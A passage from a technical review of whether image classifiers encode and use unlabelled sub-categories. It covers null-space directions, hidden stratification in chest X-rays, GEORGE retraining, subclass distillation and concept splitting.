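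People can also judge two things alike for different reasons. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) points out that THINGS judgements reflect what people know about objects as well as how the objects look. Someone might group a violin with a trumpet because both are musical instruments. People and a network, like two networks trained from different seeds, could also disagree simply because one sorts cars by type and the other by viewpoint. A fair test would have people judge similarity in type, pose and colour separately, and would include an untrained network for comparison.

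As of October 2026, no one appears to have run such a test with pictures from a single coarse class on a network trained only on coarse labels.

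## Whether hidden sub-categories affect predictions

A classifier could separate sailboats from tankers in its representation after every training run without the difference affecting its predictions. The last layer is the easiest place to check for an effect, because only one matrix multiplication remains between the representation and the scores.

### Directions that the final layer ignores

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 computes its ten scores as Wh + b, where h has 512 entries. Adding a change ν to h gives

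W(h + ν) + b = (Wh + b) + Wν

so the scores stay exactly the same if Wν = 0. W has ten rows, and each row imposes one condition on ν, which leaves at least 512 − 10 = 502 independent directions that meet all ten conditions. Mathematicians call the space of these directions the *null space* of W. The probabilities have at least one more free direction, because raising all ten scores by the same amount doesn't change them. In a network with only two classes, just one direction in h affects the probabilities.

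If the average sailboat and the average tanker differ only within the null space, a linear probe may tell the two apart perfectly, but removing the difference leaves every score unchanged. If the difference pointed in a random direction in the 512-dimensional space, on average about 2% (10/512) of its squared length would lie in the ten directions that affect the scores, and the rest would lie in the null space. Training doesn't place sub-categories at random, though, so the real share could be larger or smaller.

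*Subclass Distillation* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2020) illustrates the loss of sub-category information with a close-up of a horse's head and a network trained on CIFAR-10. The pictures with the most similar last-layer representations were all close-ups of horses' heads too. The pictures with the most similar sets of ten class scores were also horses, but the first close-up of a head ranked fifth. This is a single example, but it fits the algebra.

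Earlier layers may still use a difference that the final layer ignores. The network might use separate features for sails and for long, low hulls to recognise two kinds of ship, and the final layer might then use only what the two kinds have in common.

### What the ignored directions contain

Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, developed a way to describe the content of the ignored directions in words and pictures. Their method, SING, works on one picture at a time:

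1. Split the representation h into a part that affects the scores and a part in the null space of W, using a standard matrix factorisation called singular value decomposition.
2. Remove the null-space part. The remaining representation gives the same scores.
3. Translate both versions into CLIP's representation, where pictures can be compared with text. The translator is a linear map, fitted beforehand on pictures passed through both networks.
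4. Measure the angle between the two translations, called the *image score*. A large angle means that the removed part contained a lot of visual content.

A second measure, the *attribute score*, is the change in the angle between the translated picture and a text such as "an image of a jellyfish". It is positive if the removal moves the picture closer to the text and negative if the removal moves it away.

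According to a rough guide in the supplement to *Make it SING*, changes below about 10 degrees in the image score and 3 degrees in the attribute score are barely perceptible, while larger ones can alter pose or shape. An online demonstration, *SING* (2026), treats an image score above 12 degrees or an attribute score beyond 4 degrees in either direction as substantial.

Yadid and colleagues applied SING to five classifiers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 10,000 pictures for each. They wanted a classifier to ignore a dog's breed, pose or background, but not what makes it a dog. Its image scores should therefore be large, and its attribute scores for the correct class should be near zero. By this standard, the best network was DinoViT, a vision transformer that first trained without labels, and the worst was ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network. DinoViT's attribute scores were typically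 below 1 degree. ResNet-50's were larger and varied more between classes, with porcupines and sports cars among the highest. The two networks' rankings of the classes showed no significant correlation, so the pictures alone don't determine what ends up in the ignored directions.

In another test, Yadid and colleagues took representations of sports cars and moved them towards "an image of a jellyfish", using only directions that the final layer ignores. They set the step size to give an image score of 40 degrees. The attribute score changed by about 12 degrees in ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, 11 in ResNeXt-101, 9 in BiT (a ResNet pretrained on a larger dataset) and 5 in DinoViT. The final layer would give each altered representation the same scores as the original sports car, although there may be no real photograph that produces such a representation.

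Yadid and colleagues attribute DinoViT's advantage to its pretraining on a large and varied collection of pictures. The advantage may also come partly from having fewer ignored directions, which leaves the network less room for information that doesn't affect its predictions. DinoViT's last-layer representation has 1,024 entries for 1,000 classes, so it could have as few as 24 ignored directions. ResNet-50's has 2,048 entries and therefore at least 1,048 ignored directions.

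The translation is imprecise. On 2,000 validation pictures, the average cosine similarity between the translated representation and CLIP's own was 0.89. This corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees, more than twice the threshold for a substantial image score. Some of that error presumably cancels when the two versions of a picture are compared, but the translator was fitted only to complete representations.

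Because its translator is linear, SING, like a linear probe, can find visual content in the directions that don't affect the scores only if that content is linearly decodable. The results therefore support the idea that a representation contains such information. They don't show how much of it concerns sub-categories, and the five networks learned ImageNet's fine classes rather than coarse labels. An experimenter could test the difference between vans and sports cars directly by fitting one linear probe to the null-space part of h and another to the rest. If only the first probe can separate the two, the final layer doesn't use the linearly decodable difference between them.

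### Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs

Some sub-categories clearly affect predictions. *Hidden stratification* is the presence of unlabelled sub-categories on which a model performs differently, and its best-known example comes from chest X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019; expanded 2020) examined a DenseNet-121 trained to recognise 14 conditions, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

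A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled which pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random scan with the condition gets a higher score than a random scan without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

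(These numbers don't quite fit together. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so if all three measurements had used the same scans without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be about 0.91.)

The overall score hides missed cases of untreated pneumothorax. These matter most in a hospital because they can be fatal, whereas a patient with a drain is already receiving treatment. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* describes a related problem in a 2026 evaluation of models that process both images and text.

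The performance gap could arise because lungs that need a drain look more obviously collapsed, rather than because the network responds to the drain itself. But *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a model's confidence in pneumothorax was higher when a drain was present, even in scans of people without the condition. The severity of the collapse doesn't easily explain that result, though other features of those scans could also contribute. Drains remain a standard test case. For example, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses training sets in which 75% of the positive cases have a drain, then tests on equal numbers of scans from each of the four combinations of drain and diagnosis.

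A model can also perform worse on one sub-category without relying on such a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a hip-fracture model that found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Those scans may have contained too little visual evidence.

### What a performance gap implies

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, explain why a performance gap between two sub-categories of a class implies that the network represents them differently. The prediction is a fixed function of the representation h, so if h had the same distribution for both sub-categories, the network would make the same share of mistakes on each.

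The size of the gap even gives a minimum for how well one could decode the sub-category. Suppose a network recognises 95% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 65% of those without, and both kinds are equally common. Guess "drain" whenever the network is right and "no drain" whenever it is wrong. This guess is correct for 95% of the cases with a drain and 35% of those without, or 65% on average. In general, the guess is right with probability

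½ + ½(a − b)

where a is the higher accuracy and b is the lower. A good probe should do at least as well, since it can use everything in h.

But a performance gap between sub-categories doesn't imply that they form separate clusters. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means to last-layer representations within each class and selected pairs of clusters with different error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the scans in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The same method failed on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands that a network had learned to classify as normal or abnormal. The AUC was 0.98 for abnormal scans showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease, but each type made up nearly the same share of both clusters.

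This may be because, in a task with two classes, the final layer uses only one direction in h to compute the probabilities. A difference that causes a performance gap must therefore appear along that direction, but k-means may split the pictures by a larger difference that doesn't affect the prediction.

Clear clusters don't imply a gap in accuracy between sub-categories. Networks trained on Coarse CIFAR-10 formed separate clusters for the deer and truck sub-categories even when they made no training errors on either. Some of this structure could be harmless, and some could affect predictions on new pictures. A sub-category can also have an effect when accuracy is equal, because the network's scores can change without changing the predicted class.

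### Retraining to help the worst cluster

Sohoni and colleagues use this connection between errors and representations in GEORGE, a method for improving performance on sub-categories that nobody has labelled:

1. Train a network on the coarse labels in the usual way.
2. Compress its last-layer representations to fewer dimensions and cluster each class separately.
3. Train a new network to reduce the average loss of whichever cluster has the highest loss.
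4. Choose the version of the new network that does best on its worst cluster in a separate validation set.

The new training objective is

minimise over the weights: max_c (1/n_c) Σ_{i in c} loss_i

where n_c is the number of pictures in cluster c. Suppose 900 sedans have an average loss of 0.1 and 100 vans have an average loss of 1.0. The overall average is 0.19. A change that raises the sedans' loss to 0.2 and lowers the vans' to 0.5 would raise the overall average to 0.23, so ordinary training would count it as a step backwards. GEORGE would count it as progress, because the worst cluster's loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

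Sohoni and colleagues found that ordinary k-means clustering often missed small groups, which were frequently the ones on which the network performed poorly. They therefore searched for additional small clusters and filtered out those that seemed spurious. They also clustered by the component of h that affects the prediction, since sub-categories with different losses should differ along it.

The four datasets used to test GEORGE include Waterbirds, a version of MNIST, and CelebA. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. In the MNIST version, the network classifies digits only by whether they are below 5, and few of the digits are 8s. In CelebA, the network classifies photographs of celebrities as blond or not blond, and only 6% of the blond people are men.

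| Dataset | Worst sub-category, usual training | Worst sub-category, GEORGE | Overall, usual training | Overall, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| MNIST with few 8s | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |

GEORGE improved the worst accuracy on all three datasets but modestly lowered overall accuracy. The paper's headline gain of up to 22 percentage points comes from Waterbirds with a different validation set, which contained a larger share of the rare combinations and so made it easier to choose a good version of the network.

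On CelebA, GEORGE still fell far short of the 89.3% that similar retraining achieved with the true sub-category labels. The cluster that best matched blond men included most of them, but women could make up a large majority of its pictures. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered representations from BiT instead, accuracy on the worst sub-category rose to 87.3%. The hair-colour classifier's representations therefore seem to have been poorly suited to finding blond men. On the other datasets, however, the classifier's own representations worked better than BiT's.

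The fourth dataset, ISIC, contains photographs of skin lesions, which the network classifies as malignant or benign. About half of the benign pictures include a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. On pictures without a patch, the AUC was 0.922 with the usual training and 0.912 with GEORGE. Retraining with the true sub-category labels instead of GEORGE's clusters gave 0.923, so poor clusters can't be the main reason retraining didn't help.

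The ISIC clusters were still informative. In 70% of the runs, GEORGE found an unlabelled group among the pictures without patches, and at least 77% of that group had needed a biopsy for diagnosis. The ordinary network's AUC was 0.875 on lesions that needed a biopsy, compared with 0.957 overall. A hospital could therefore use the clusters to recognise that the overall score overstates the network's performance on these lesions, even if it has no better model.

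### Searching for weak subgroups in medical images

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects to clustering a classifier's own representations because training encourages a network to discard incidental differences, such as how a technician took the scan. Sohoni and colleagues' argument partly answers this objection, because a difference that is completely absent from the representation can't produce a performance gap. But a difference that is still present could be too weak for a clustering algorithm to find.

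In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by taking visual information from CLIP. They combine CLIP's representation of each picture with the predictions of the classifier under test, then divide the pictures into 15 groups. The method doesn't use the correct diagnoses, so a hospital could also use it to group new, unlabelled scans.

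The researchers first added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines, and made both more common in scans with an enlarged heart. An analyst who knew only about the lines would have missed the larger performance gap caused by the tag. The method found groups that revealed this gap without using information about either mark.

They then tested unaltered images. For chest X-rays, accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. Dividing patients by recorded characteristics, such as age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no gap that large. The groups didn't match those characteristics well, so it isn't clear what the difficult scans had in common. For skin lesions, the groups did match visible features such as colour and size.

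The most extreme result, an accuracy of only 5% on one group of skin lesions, may not reflect a distinct sub-category. The group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the classifier must have called at least about 95% of the benign ones malignant. Predictions strongly influenced how the method formed its groups, and malignant lesions are rare, so the method could have collected many false alarms in one group even if they didn't share a distinctive appearance.

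A group on which a network performs poorly is a better starting point for investigation than a cluster chosen for its appearance, but someone still has to work out what causes the errors. Detection methods can also disagree. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, includes 13 methods. Ten agreed on each of three known links between sex and appearance in CelebA, but only five to eight agreed on clinical data.

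### Teaching a smaller network with invented subclasses

Sub-categories can also be useful when the network doesn't perform badly on any group. *Distillation* trains a small "student" network to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". If the teacher gives a picture a 90% chance of being a cat and a 9% chance of being a dog, the student learns that this cat looks somewhat like a dog. With only two classes, the student learns much less from the probabilities.

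Müller and colleagues therefore had the teacher divide each class into subclasses of its own. If each class has s subclasses, the probability of class j is

P(class j) = P(j, 1) + P(j, 2) + … + P(j, s)

and the usual loss applies only to this sum. The student then learns to match all the separate subclass probabilities. The sum doesn't change if the teacher puts every picture of a class in the same subclass, so Müller and colleagues added a second loss that encourages it to spread the pictures out.

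The test used CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into two groups of five. Without the second loss, the teacher's subclasses matched the original classes for 39.3% of test pictures, compared with the 20% expected from knowing only the merged class. With the second loss, the figure rose to 64.6%, and the best of three runs reached 70.2%. Most mistakes involved birds, cats and deer.

The student from the best run was more accurate than students taught in other ways. An AlexNet trained only on the two labels classified 89.1% of pictures correctly. Ordinary distillation and matching the teacher's last-layer representation each raised this to 90.1%, and subclass distillation raised it to about 91.4%. That is close to the 91.3% that an AlexNet trained on all ten original labels reached on the two-class task. Müller and colleagues suggest that a student matching the whole representation wastes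 capacity on directions that don't matter for the task.

The subclasses did not improve the teacher's own two-class accuracy, which was 94.2%, compared with 94.3% for an ordinary network. The experiment therefore shows that sub-category information can improve another network's predictions, but not that the teacher relied on it. It also provides little evidence about ordinary classifiers, which are trained without a loss that favors dividing classes into subclasses.

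In a test on handwritten digits grouped into two classes, Müller and colleagues trained a student network only on a teacher network's relative probabilities for the subclasses within each class. The student received neither the class labels nor the teacher's class probabilities, but it still learned to predict the class. Differences within a class can evidently carry information about the class itself.

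### Splitting concepts and correcting them

The most direct evidence would come from changing a sub-category inside a network and checking whether the prediction changes. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) do this in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, using a type of image model that first predicts concepts chosen by people, such as "contains vegetables". The model represents each concept as a list of numbers and predicts the final label from these lists.

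Their method, Concept Splitting, looks for finer concepts such as "contains onions" inside those lists. It trains one sparse autoencoder on pictures where the model detects vegetables and another on pictures where it doesn't. Each autoencoder feature is a possible sub-concept, and the pictures that activate it become its examples. Hill and colleagues then train a new model that predicts both the original concepts and the discovered ones.

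On five datasets with known finer concepts, the new model predicted the discovered concepts with an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.93. The same architecture without the discovered labels scored 0.73 to 0.88. These averages include only features that matched a known concept reasonably well, so they don't show how many features had no clear meaning.

ImageNet has no sub-concept labels for comparison, so Hill and colleagues asked 20 people to judge the results. CLIP supplied a name for each sub-concept. Participants judged the name to be an example or synonym of the original concept in 67.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% for random words. They judged that a picture assigned to a sub-concept matched the sub-concept's name in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random pictures.

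The comparison with random pictures is too easy a test. If the sub-concept is "poodle", most random ImageNet pictures don't even show a dog, so a feature that detected dogs of every breed would also pass. Random pictures of dogs would test whether the feature identifies poodles. People also answered "no" for 38.7% of the pictures that Concept Splitting had assigned, so many of the names or assignments were wrong.

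Adding sub-concepts had little effect on accuracy. On ImageNet, the model with sub-concepts classified 78% of pictures correctly, compared with 79% for the original concept model and 77% for a network without concepts. The largest drop was on a dataset of bird species, from 76% to 74%.

Hill and colleagues then corrected the model's sub-concept predictions. For example, if the model missed onions in a kitchen scene, they set the probability of "contains onions" to one and let the model predict the label again. Correcting some sub-concepts improved accuracy, while correcting others had no effect or slightly reduced it. In models trained without the discovered labels, corrections could reduce accuracy more.

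This shows that sub-concepts can affect an image model's predictions, but the model had been trained with the discovered labels and with random corrections of this kind. The result doesn't show whether the original model used the difference between onions and carrots before anyone split the concept.

### Replacing an activation with a cluster's centre

One test replaces an activation with the centre of a cluster and runs the rest of the network without retraining it. A 2026 experiment did this with the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after using k-means to divide its activations into 2,048 clusters. The prompt ended with "import java", and the model normally continued with a Java package that begins with "java". When the experimenter replaced the last activation with the centre of a cluster associated with "org", the model continued with a package that begins with "org" instead.

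In a second example, the centre of a cluster for full stops made the model start a new sentence halfway through the old one. Two examples can't show how often the method works. Both examples also replace nearly all of the activation, so the effect may come from the whole word rather than from the difference between two similar clusters.

An equivalent test for vans and sports cars would change only what separates them. Let μ_V and μ_S be the average last-layer representations of the two kinds. Moving a van by the difference between these averages changes its scores by

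Δz = W(μ_S − μ_V)

If Δz is zero, the average difference has no effect on the final layer's scores. Suppose instead that the move raises the automobile score by 0.5 and lowers the truck score by 0.5. Take a van that scored 5.5 for automobile, 3.5 for truck and 0 for everything else. The move would raise its predicted probability of being an automobile from 86% to 93%. The predicted class would stay the same, so an experiment that measured only accuracy would not detect the effect.

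As of October 2026, no one appears to have published this test for sub-categories that an image classifier learned without labels. The closest result in an ordinary classifier is Sharma's experiment with aircraft, where removing one sparse feature barely changed the score for the correct class. However, those features mostly represented parts of aircraft rather than sub-categories.

Anyone with a trained network and finer labels for some pictures could calculate how a sub-category difference affects the class scores. At the last layer, this would take a single matrix multiplication. In an earlier layer, the experimenter would have to shift the activation along the sub-category direction, run the remaining layers, and compare the change in scores with the changes produced by shifts of the same length in random directions. Without that comparison, a large change might only mean that the altered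 activation no longer resembles one produced by a real picture.
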